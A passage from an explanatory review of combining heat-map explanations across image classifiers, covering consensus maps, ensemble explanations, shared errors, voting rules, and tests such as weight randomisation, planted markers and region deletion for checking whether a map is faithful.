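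The consensus maps were tested against hand-drawn outlines of the birds. The measure was average precision, which treats a map as a ranking of pixels and equals 1 if every bird pixel ranks above every background pixel.

| Method | Consensus map | Best single network | AlexNet (least accurate network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.704 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.571 |

The consensus maps matched the outlines better than any single network's maps, although the margin was small with SmoothGrad. Combining the networks' predictions also raised the accuracy of species identification to 85.9%, compared with 83.4% for the best single network.

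### Closeness to the consensus and accuracy

Li and colleagues then gave each network a consensus score, which measures how similar its maps are to the consensus maps. Networks with higher scores tended to be more accurate. The correlation between score and accuracy on ImageNet was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad, and on birds it was 0.91 and 0.88. In smaller committees of about 20 networks for cars, flowers and food, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 with LIME.

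On ImageNet, much of this correlation comes from the difference between weak and strong networks. Among the 51 networks with an accuracy above 75%, the published LIME scores correlate with accuracy at only about 0.03. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there is no positive correlation within the ResNet family. For example, ResNet18 is 71.5% accurate and has a consensus score of 0.816, while a ResNet152 variant is 80.1% accurate and scores only 0.793. On birds, however, the correlation among networks above 75% accuracy is still about 0.6.

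A high consensus score can therefore help distinguish a good network from a poor one, but on ImageNet it does not help choose between good ones. The choice of committee may also contribute to the correlation. Most of the ImageNet networks were fairly accurate, so the consensus mainly reflects what accurate networks' maps have in common. Li and colleagues chose well-known networks that performed well, and noted that a committee consisting mostly of networks that guess at random would produce a flat consensus map.

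They also had about thirty people compare maps from five of the networks and choose the ones that better revealed how the network had made its prediction. The participants' choices ranked the networks in the same order as the consensus score did. But the participants could not see how a network had reached its answer, so their choices are evidence of plausibility.

Committees of 15 networks matched the outlines nearly as well as all 85 bird networks did. Li and colleagues found this by drawing 20 random committees of each size from the 85 and comparing their LIME consensus maps with the outlines. The result applies to random selections from this pool, in which many networks have closely related designs. The 2023 journal version recommends 15 networks and adds that 5 may be enough. LIME takes about 15 seconds per network and image on one graphics processor, so a committee of 15 takes almost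 four minutes per image, compared with about 45 seconds for SmoothGrad.

### The objection to object outlines

Comparing a map with an object's outline assumes that a good classifier uses the object and nothing else. Li and colleagues state this assumption openly, taking the useful features in a picture of a single object to be that object's pixels. The assumption is plausible for birds, since the species label depends on the bird itself. Networks whose maps matched the outlines better were also more accurate, with correlations above 0.9, but this trend across many networks does not show that any particular map is faithful.

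In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop paper on using heat maps to outline objects, Somani and Prasad argue that such maps are meant to show the basis of a classifier's decision, not the full extent of an object. A bird classifier may rely on part of a perch or on foliage that often appears with a certain species. A faithful map of this classifier would match the bird's outline poorly, as would a map of a classifier that recognises a car by the road, and it would also lower the classifier's consensus score. If a network recognises the bird by its beak alone, a faithful map would also match the outline poorly, because it would leave out the rest of the body.

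This may partly explain why the consensus maps did so well. If one network uses the beak, another the wing and a third the tail, the average of their maps covers most of the bird, even though no single network used most of it. The average would then match the bird's outline better than any of the three maps, but would describe each network less accurately than its own map does.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues test the objection more directly. Besides averaging the maps, they tried a method that learns from hand-drawn outlines how to combine them. They measured how often the most important point fell on the object, and also removed pixels in order of importance, as in the deletion test.

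| Map | Most important point on the object (higher is better) | Pixel-removal score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single methods, on average | 0.72 | 0.051 |
| Average of standardised maps | 0.79 | 0.023 |
| Combination trained on outlines | 0.81 | 0.102 |

The combination trained on outlines located the object best but had by far the worst pixel-removal score, so a combined map can become more plausible and less faithful at the same time. The plain average improved on the typical single map in both respects. The comparison used 500 photographs, 400 of them for training, so the small difference between 0.79 and 0.81 may be chance.

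Somani and Prasad also found that whether merging maps improves their match with outlines depends on the images. They merged the maps of several methods for a ResNet-50, giving more weight to maps that were concentrated and to maps that were similar to the others. The merged map overlapped more with the outlines than the best single method's map on birds (0.77 against 0.72) and on everyday objects (0.78 against 0.71). On underwater photographs, its overlap was 0.55, while Grad-CAM++ reached 0.74.

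### Explaining an ensemble that makes the prediction

Some developers combine maps because they also combine predictions. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a system that runs nine networks on each chest X-ray and averages their Grad-CAM maps, mainly for findings to which the ensemble gives a probability above 0.5. When the networks' predictions for a finding conflict, clinicians can compare the separate maps to see where they differ.

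The paper describes the average as more reliable than a single network's map. The average varies less when one network changes, but that does not necessarily make it more faithful. The maps are also limited to diseases with a predicted probability above 0.5, so doctors would normally see no map for a disease that the ensemble had missed.

Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the authenticity ratings predicted by 60 models, ten for each of their six backbones, and found that this ensemble predicted human ratings better than the individual models did. To explain the ensemble, they used all 60 models to make pixel-masking maps for a small sample of images.

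With this method, combining the maps needs no normalisation. If the ensemble's prediction F is the average of the predictions f₁ to f₆₀, then for an image I and a masked copy I′

F(I) − F(I′) = (1/60) Σⱼ [fⱼ(I) − fⱼ(I′)]

The left side is the mask's effect on the ensemble, and the right side is the average of its effects on the 60 models. The average of the raw maps is therefore exactly the ensemble's own masking map. All values are in rating points, and a model whose prediction changes more has more influence on the map because it also has more influence on the ensemble's prediction. Scaling each map to 0–1 before averaging would break this equality.

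The drawback is the computing time, which was around two hours per image. Three masks at each of 50,176 positions produce about 150,000 masked copies of each image, and all 60 models have to process every copy. RISE or LIME would need far fewer copies but would introduce some random error.

### Combining convolutional networks and transformers

Neither the committees of Li and colleagues nor the ensemble of Re Depaolini and Hasson included transformers, which Li and colleagues left for future work. Stefani and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba in 2026 but did not merge the maps. Their correlations still give some idea of what an average of the maps would look like.

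If software standardises three maps and averages them, the correlation between one map and the average depends only on the correlations between the three maps. For map 1 it is

(1 + r₁₂ + r₁₃) / √(3 + 2(r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between maps 1 and 2, and so on. On birds, the correlations were 0.74 between ResNet-50 and the transformer and 0.16 between Vision Mamba and each of them. An image with these values would have an average map that correlates at 0.84 with the maps of ResNet-50 and the transformer, but at only 0.58 with Vision Mamba's. The average would mostly show what the first two models' maps have in common. That would be misleading if Vision Mamba's map were the faithful one.

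On chest X-rays, where the maps had little in common, the same calculation gives correlations with the average of 0.65 for ResNet-50, 0.66 for the transformer and 0.54 for Vision Mamba. Three unrelated maps would each have a correlation of 0.58 with their average, because each map is a third of it, so these values do not necessarily indicate moderate agreement. For m unrelated maps, the figure is 1/√m, which is 0.45 for a committee of 5 and 0.11 for one of 81. In a small committee, it is therefore better to compare each map with the average of the others.

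Stefani and colleagues also conclude that agreement between models cannot replace agreement with people, and that researchers have to measure the two separately. On faces, for example, the transformer's maps agreed better with ResNet-50's than with human gaze. A consensus map can therefore differ from what people look at even when the models agree well.

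## When does combining maps fail, and what does the combined map explain?

Averaging cancels errors that vary from map to map, but not errors that all the maps share. Even an average without errors may not describe any of the models, because the models may have used different parts of the image.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

For one region of an image, the value in model j's map is the sum of three parts:

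Mⱼ = Eⱼ + S + Nⱼ

Eⱼ is the region's true importance to model j. S is an error that every map shares, such as a bright strip that zero padding produces along the border. Nⱼ is an error specific to model j's map. Averaging m maps partly cancels the Nⱼ errors, because some are positive and others negative, but does not reduce S.

Suppose the total error, S + Nⱼ, has a variance of 1 in each map and a correlation of ρ between any two maps. The error of the average then has a variance of

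ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With a correlation of 0.4, this gives:

| Maps in the average | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0.40 |

Combining the first five maps removes almost half of the error variance, and adding the next fifteen removes only 0.09 more. The variance never falls below 0.4, however many maps are combined.

The spread between the maps doesn't reveal a shared error, S. S raises or lowers all the maps by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same however large S is. Twenty maps can therefore agree closely even when they are all wrong in the same place.

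Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proved that the error of an average map is never greater than the mean error of its members. They assumed a "true" map exists and measured error as squared distance from it. The members' mean error then equals the error of the average map plus the members' mean squared distance from that average. For example, if two maps overstate a region's importance by 1 and 5, their squared errors are 1 and 25, with a mean of 13. The average map overstates it by 3, for a squared error of 9, and the remaining 4 is the two maps' mean squared distance from the average. The proof does not guarantee that the average map is as accurate as the best member, and in this example its error of 9 is much larger than the better map's error of 1.

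*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to weighted averages and several common quality measures. One is infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts when part of the image is removed and the actual change. The gain from combining maps equals their diversity, so averaging nearly identical maps barely helps.

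Their method also chooses the weights for each image by minimising the quality measure. In one test, they measured how much a map changed when they altered the image slightly, so steadier maps scored lower. On VGG16, the plain average scored 0.596, the best single method 0.515 and the optimised combination 0.424. The plain average scored worse than the best single method on four of five networks, while the optimised combination scored best on all five. A low score doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a map that never changed would score perfectly.

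Combining explanations from different kinds of model may not make them more robust. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combined three explanations, including those of a nearest-neighbour model and a random forest, and the combination was only about as robust as its components were on average.

### Backbones that probably share errors

Convolutional networks with the same stride, padding and pretraining data are the most likely to share errors. Standard ResNets and DenseNets both have a coarse 7 by 7 grid, and zero padding can add border patterns to both. If they were also trained on the same photographs, their features may respond to the same conspicuous objects. A method that highlights strong features regardless of whether the head uses them would then make the same mistake on both networks.

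This is an inference from how the networks are built. Neither Li and colleagues, in their study of consensus maps, nor Re Depaolini and Hasson measured how strongly map errors correlate between backbones. The agreement between the two VGG networks' pixel-masking maps is only weak evidence, because both networks also relied on image quality.

Mixing convolutional networks and transformers in a committee helps if their errors differ. For example, a high-norm token in a transformer can produce a bright spot on empty sky. A ResNet's map has no matching spot, so averaging the two maps halves its brightness. Suppose each network's error has a variance of 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.4 within each family and 0 between families. The average of ten convolutional networks and ten transformers then has an error variance of 0.23, compared with 0.43 for twenty networks from one family.

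Combining maps can fail even when their errors differ, if one map is much worse than the other. If a convolutional network's map has an error variance of 1 and a transformer's has 4, their average has a variance of 1.25 even when the errors are unrelated, so the convolutional network's map is better on its own. Two transformers can also share an error, such as attending to empty background, that neither shares with a ResNet.

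Training the models on different data does not necessarily help either. Xu and colleagues trained models on separate parts of a dataset to make their explanations more independent, then combined the explanations. They report no meaningful difference between this and combining explanations from models trained on the same data. Training on different images would not, for example, remove the limits of a 7 by 7 grid.

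### Fusing several maps of one backbone

Some methods combine different class activation maps from a single network. These maps all describe the same decision, so they share the evidence term E, and researchers can test the combined map on that network.

*Fusion-CAM* combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. It first sets the lowest 10% of Grad-CAM's values to zero. It then weights each map by the class score that the network gives when only the highlighted area is visible, minus the score for a black image, and adds the two weighted maps. In a last step, it merges this sum, L₁, with the weighted Score-CAM map, L₂, at each pixel:

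fused value = s · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − s) · (L₁ + L₂)/2, where s = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|

Where the two values are similar, the fused value is close to the larger one, and where they differ greatly, it is close to their average. For values of 0.8 and 0.4, s is 0.6 and the fused value is 0.72. The table compares the methods on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50.

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
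|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 61.19 | 18.23 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 64.90 | 21.13 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 |

The fused map has the best average drop and insertion score, but Grad-CAM alone has a better deletion score. The fusion formula may explain this, because its result is never below the average of L₁ and L₂, so a false highlight in only one of them keeps at least half its strength. This tends to make maps broader, and the average drop favours broad maps. Grad-CAM at the last feature maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 already shows what each cell added to the class score. Adding Score-CAM can make the map more complete, but the combined map no longer shows those exact contributions.

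Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, took a simpler approach to explaining a DenseNet-161 that distinguishes live faces from fakes such as masks and printed photographs. Their method, Ensemble-CAM, averages the network's Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps and keeps only the brightest 10% of the result. To test it, they covered the rest of the image and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They did the same with the brightest 10% of each separate map and with random areas of the same size.

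| Area left visible | Average drop in confidence (%) | Changed predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 28.75 | 35.33 |
| HiResCAM | 37.08 | 50.58 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21.21 | 27.05 |
| Ensemble-CAM | 15.43 | 15.90 |
| Random | 26.42 | 26.90 |

Ensemble-CAM clearly did best, but Grad-CAM and HiResCAM did worse than random areas. Those two maps may have been poor, or the score may depend on something other than finding the evidence, such as the shape of the visible area. Covering 90% of a face may also push the network towards one of its two answers. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also differed greatly from each other, although they should give the same picture at the last feature maps of an ordinary DenseNet. This suggests that the software took the feature maps from an earlier layer.

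Combining maps can reduce noise that affects only one method, and it protects against relying on a single method that fails on an image. It cannot remove an error that all the maps share. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both highlighted the region that the network built by Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not use. Any positively weighted sum of the two maps is also positive wherever both are positive. HiResCAM correctly gave that region zero, but including it in an average only dilutes the error. For example, if Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ each give a cell 0.6 and HiResCAM gives it 0, the average is still 0.4.

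### Voting on the most important squares

Instead of averaging importance values, a program can treat each map as a ballot that ranks the squares of an image. A Borda count gives each square points according to its rank and adds them up. The Kemeny–Young rule finds the order that has the fewest disagreements with the ballots over pairs of squares. Such rules have theoretical guarantees, but only if the ballots scatter around one true ranking in a particular way:

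P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ · d(π, π*))

Here π is a map's ranking, π* is the true ranking, d is the distance between them, and γ sets how quickly large errors become rare. Rankings must be more common the closer they are to the truth.

Xu and colleagues tested whether this assumption matters. Their main experiment combined maps from ten methods within one model, so it did not test combining maps from different backbones. They applied each voting rule to all the maps, then only to selected top maps whose distances from the combined ranking fitted the formula.

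The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs and on images of skin lesions, after masking the 20 most important squares. Lower values are better in every column. The "unchanged" columns presumably give the share of predictions that stayed the same, since masking the right squares should change more of them. Arrows show the effect of selecting the maps.

| Combination | Accuracy, photographs | Unchanged, photographs | Accuracy, skin | Unchanged, skin |
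|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single map | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.57 |

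The simple average scored worse than the best single map in every column. Selecting which maps to combine improved the voting rules almost everywhere, and they then beat the best single map on three of the four measures. On photographs, however, masking the best single map's squares still changed more predictions than masking those chosen by any vote.

The improvement may come from selecting the top maps rather than from fitting the formula. The table does not include a simple average of the selected maps, which would help separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues also measured distances from the combined ranking because the true ranking is unknown. Maps that share an error would cluster around a wrong ranking and could still pass the test.

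Applying the same filter to several backbones could also discard a real difference between the models. If half of them use an animal's ears and the other half use a caption, their rankings form two groups instead of scattering around a single ranking. Keeping only one group would make the maps fit the formula better, but only because the other group had been removed.

### Models that use different evidence

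Suppose five models all recognise a fox, and each has a perfectly faithful map without any errors:

| Model | Ears | Tail | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average map describes a model that relies mainly on the ears and slightly on the tail and the caption, and none of the five models works that way. Adding more models would make the average more stable, but it would still not describe any one of them. Rieger and Hansen's proof does not apply here because it assumes one true map, and these models have three.

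*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related result about ranking features by importance. When two features carry much the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then match every model, stay the same after retraining and decide which feature is more important. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated in lending data, so retraining a credit model can change which appears more important. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

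Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but reports a tie between features that are equally useful overall, even if each model clearly prefers one of them. Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for the number of models needed to settle an order:

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

Δ is the average difference in importance between two features, and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If σ is twice Δ, averaging 11 models leaves a risk of about 5% of ranking the two features in the wrong order. If Δ is zero, averaging more models cannot establish an order.

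The theorem concerns a feature's importance to a whole model, not a heat map of one picture. But the basic argument also applies to heat maps, because it needs only two models that rank the same two regions in opposite orders. For example, an animal's ears and tail are usually visible together, so one network may learn to rely on the ears and another on the tail.

### What a consensus map can answer

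A consensus map cannot show which evidence one deployed model used. If a company runs model E, hiding the caption would change the model's answer, but the averaged map marks the ears. Averaging is least helpful when the deployed model has an unusual fault, because in a committee of fifteen, evidence that only one model uses appears at one fifteenth of its strength. If a hospital used one network for diagnosis but showed doctors a consensus map, the map could hide the fault they were supposed to notice.

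If the separate maps are faithful, the combined map can give some indication of what most models in a committee use. In the example, it correctly ranks the ears first. But an average depends on both how many models use a region and how strongly they use it. If two of five models give region 1 an importance of 1 and the rest give it 0, its average is 0.4. If all five give region 2 an importance of 0.3, its average is lower, although every model uses it. The medians are 0 and 0.3, which better reflect what most of the models use. Even then, the result applies only to the chosen committee, because a collection of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet is not a random sample of all possible models.

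A consensus map can also suggest where the data hold usable signal, meaning information that a model could use to predict the label. If faithful maps show that several models use a region, it probably contains such information. A region with a low value may contain it too. The tail averages only 0.2, yet model D can recognise the fox from the tail alone. The other models may not have used the tail because the ears were easier to learn. Training a new model on pictures that show only the tail would test more directly whether it holds usable signal.

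In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) made a similar distinction for Shapley values. Suppose a model uses only the caption, but in the training pictures the caption always appears with a fox. One version of the calculation changes the animal while leaving the caption in place. It gives the animal no importance, which is true to the model. Another version takes into account that a fox makes the caption likely, so it gives the animal some of the credit, which reflects a relationship in the data. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and a different version worked better in each of their examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

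A consensus map may correctly highlight a signal in the data that nobody should rely on. For example, if every fox picture in a collection has a caption, the caption predicts the label in that collection, but it could be useless on pictures from elsewhere.

### Explaining the averaged predictor

If people use the models' average prediction, the ensemble is the deployed model, and the average of its members' raw masking maps describes it.

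Scaling the maps separately can distort that description badly. Suppose hiding region 1 lowers only model A's rating, by 8 points, and hiding region 2 lowers only model B's, by 0.4 points. Hiding region 1 then lowers the average rating by 4 points, and hiding region 2 lowers it by 0.2. But if software scales each map to a maximum of 1 before averaging, both regions get an importance of 0.5, although region 1 matters twenty times as much to the ensemble.

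Explanations also agree more between ensembles than between individual networks. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) found this in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, after training 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets and varying only the random starting weights. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports the same for gradient-based maps, with similarity increasing linearly as the ensembles grew. On German credit data, the lists of most important features for two separate models shared little more than one feature on average. Neither finding means that an ensemble's explanation is a better account of any one member.

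In the authenticity study by Re Depaolini and Hasson, the 60-model ensemble's predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with an average of 0.64 for single models on the best backbone, Barlow Twins. The typical error fell from 7.0 to 6.0 points on the 100-point scale. A second ensemble, which learned how much weight to give each model, reached 0.71, though on a different split of the test pictures.

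Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that different backbones capture different evidence, which would help explain the gain. But the comparison is between an ensemble of 60 models and single models, and averaging the ten Barlow Twins heads might also have improved on 0.64. Twenty of the 60 models used VGG backbones, which predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality. A faithful map of the ensemble would therefore include the VGG models' quality cues, so it would not necessarily show what makes a picture look authentic to people.

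Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that LIME was not a usable substitute for pixel masking with this ensemble, because its maps correlated with the pixel-masking maps at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Pixel masking took hours per image and required roughly nine million runs of the models, whereas LIME, with its 1,200 masked copies, required only 72,000. LIME's simple model also reproduced the ensemble's responses to those copies fairly well, explaining about 60 to 70% of their variation.

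Some of that mismatch may come from how each method hides pixels. LIME replaced irregular regions with the image's average colour, while pixel masking used black squares. An ensemble can respond differently to these changes, so two maps can disagree even if each accurately shows the effect of its own masks.

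## How can one test whether a map shows what a particular model used?

It makes sense to start with the quick tests, scrambling the model's weights and requesting a map for another class, since either can rule out a mapping method. Planting evidence in the training data means training a new model, but it shows whether the method can highlight a known cause. Changing the image is the only direct test of what the model in question used, but the results can be hard to interpret because altered images are unlike those the model learned from.

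### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's map with the map from the same network after they replaced its weights with random numbers. If the two maps are alike, the map cannot depend on what the network learned. They replaced the weights in stages, from the last layer back to the first. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

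Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single convolution with random weights can produce such maps, so a bird can be recognisable in a map because of the architecture alone.

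A method can pass or fail depending on how one compares the maps. In maps from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to about zero when it included them. Grad-CAM passed overall, but its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backprop when measured by structural similarity (SSIM).

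*qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives an example from a small transformer with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps shared only 10.9% of their brightest tenth, close to the 10% expected by chance. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map had failed the test. Cosine similarity is high for any two fairly even maps without negative values. For example, if two regions have importances of (1.0, 1.2) in one map and (1.2, 1.0) in the other, the similarity is 0.98, although the maps rank the regions in opposite orders.

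A useless map can also pass the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that random noise gets a nearly perfect score when SSIM is the measure, because noise is unrelated to any other map. Noisy gradient maps benefit in the same way. In their experiments, Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but clearly better when they covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output.

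Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after scrambling. In a ResNet, skip connections carry information around each layer, so scrambling one late layer of a ResNet-34 left many class scores close to their old values, and the map barely changed as a result. Even without skip connections, strong features stay strong when only the later layers are scrambled. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted neuron. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

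The choice of images also matters. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) noted that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test on this task, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

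*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revisions of the test. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other checks whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random, instead of using similarity measures. A pass means the same thing under both revisions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the test the bare minimum any explanation method must satisfy.

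### Requesting a map for another class

If a map explains why the model chose "fox", the map for "dog" should usually look different. Last-layer attention and attention rollout always fail this test, because neither uses a class score. Other methods have to be tested by experiment.

*CASE* (Williamson, Dwyer and Ji, 2025) tested six methods on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each correctly classified image, each method made one map for the most probable class and another for the runner-up. The test measured how many of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps shared. Two random maps would share 5% of them. A method passed if the median share was significantly below 50% (p < 0.05), which is a lenient limit. The table gives the p-values. The paper's own method, also called CASE, removes the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the model most often confuses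 with it.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Layer-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
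| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, at one of two layers. Williamson and colleagues suggest that DenseNet's last convolution is unusually selective, since fewer than 20 of its feature maps were active for a typical class, compared with about 1,050 at the final normalisation. A simpler reason may be that this convolution produces only 32 feature maps in the standard DenseNet-201, whereas the head receives 1,920. A map made from those 32 leaves out most of what the head uses, so the pass is weak evidence about the network as a whole.

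Grad-CAM's maps are exact for networks with the pooled ending, so its failure on ResNet-50 does not mean it was wrong about the class scores. Suppose an animal's face adds 5 to the scores for both "fox" and "dog", while its tail adds 2 to "fox" and nothing to "dog". Correct maps for both classes would be brightest on the face, although only the tail makes the scores differ. A method that fails this test may still show what supported a class, but not what distinguished it from the alternative. The top two classes are often similar, such as a green lizard and an American chameleon, so the test is worth repeating with a very different class.

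Noise passes this test as easily as it passes the randomisation test, so passing is not evidence of faithfulness. When Williamson and colleagues covered the image pixels that were brightest in CASE's maps for ResNet-50, the model's confidence fell by 0.141 on average, hardly more than the 0.136 for Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, the drop was 0.132 for CASE and 0.154 for Layer-CAM.

### Planting evidence

Nobody yet knows what the correct map would look like, but researchers can find out by training a model on images with a marker that predicts the label. They first confirm that the model relies on the marker by testing it on images without one, then check whether the maps highlight the marker.

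Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, pasted a ball at a random position into every cat picture and none of the dog pictures. They used two backbones, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1. Without the balls, accuracy fell from 99% to 74% for EfficientNet and from 97% to 80% for MobileNet, which confirmed that both networks relied on the ball. Neither relied on it completely, since a network that did would label every ball-free picture a dog and be right only about half the time on a balanced set.

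For cats, the maps revealed the problem. About 70 to 90% of each map's total value lay on the cat in networks trained without the ball, compared with 20 to 50% in networks trained with it. The ball's share rose from at most about 10% to between 30 and 80%, depending on the method and backbone. Grad-CAM often had the largest share in the right place, but its brightest pixels tended to lie elsewhere.

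For dogs, the maps still looked sensible, highlighting the dog about as strongly as the normal networks' maps did. Schaaf and colleagues then replaced the highlighted regions with random pixels, step by step, and recorded the average drop in the prediction. The table gives the results for EfficientNet, where a larger drop means that the highlighted pixels mattered more.

| Training and class | Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Score-CAM | Random regions |
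|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ball, "cat" | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| With ball, "dog" | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Without ball, "cat" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Without ball, "dog" | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

In the network trained with the ball, destroying the dog had no more effect than destroying random regions. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network based its decisions almost entirely on the ball. If so, "dog" would mainly mean that there was no ball, and a map can't highlight something missing from the picture. But the normal network showed almost the same pattern for cats. A classifier with two classes has to give a ruined picture one of two labels, and the label it defaults to will seem not to depend on anything in the picture. Adding a ball to a dog picture would be a better test than removing the dog.

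A map can also highlight the place where a marker usually appears when the marker is absent. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognise cars by a white square in one corner. On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell inside it. On pictures without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. The textbook presents this as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map exposes the shortcut even without the square. That interpretation is reasonable if adding a square there would change the classifier's answer. However, a map that marked the same corner whatever the model had learned would score just as well, so the test also needs a model trained without the square.

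Some methods are poor at locating planted evidence. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to outline handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. One digit always appeared with a particular texture, in either the upper or the lower half of the picture. The researchers checked that a network relied on the texture by measuring how much worse it outlined that digit when the textures were random. Gradient-based maps were noisy and reflected the texture poorly. The researchers' own method, which searches for the smallest part of the background that preserves the prediction, located it much better.

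A test with a planted marker shows only whether a method can reveal that kind of evidence. A white square or a ball is compact and easy to see, whereas a real shortcut might be a slight difference in contrast across the whole picture. The marker should therefore resemble the suspected shortcut in size and strength, and the test model should have the same backbone as the model under investigation.

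### Changing the highlighted region

The most direct test is to remove the region that the map highlights and see whether the output changes. The test needs a control, because removing any part of a picture may change the output. *AnswerMap* (2026) applies such a test to models that answer questions about pictures. If a map is faithful, removing the highlighted region should make a correct answer wrong, while removing a random region of the same size should not.

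*AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf diseases, shows why the control matters. Two kinds of class activation map had deletion scores of 0.356 and 0.340, where lower is better, but removing pixels at random scored 0.225. The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills most of the picture and the signs of disease are spread across it, so most of the evidence remains after the map's brightest patch is removed. Scattered holes may also damage the texture of the whole leaf, which one compact hole does not. A fair control region should therefore match the highlighted one in shape as well as size.

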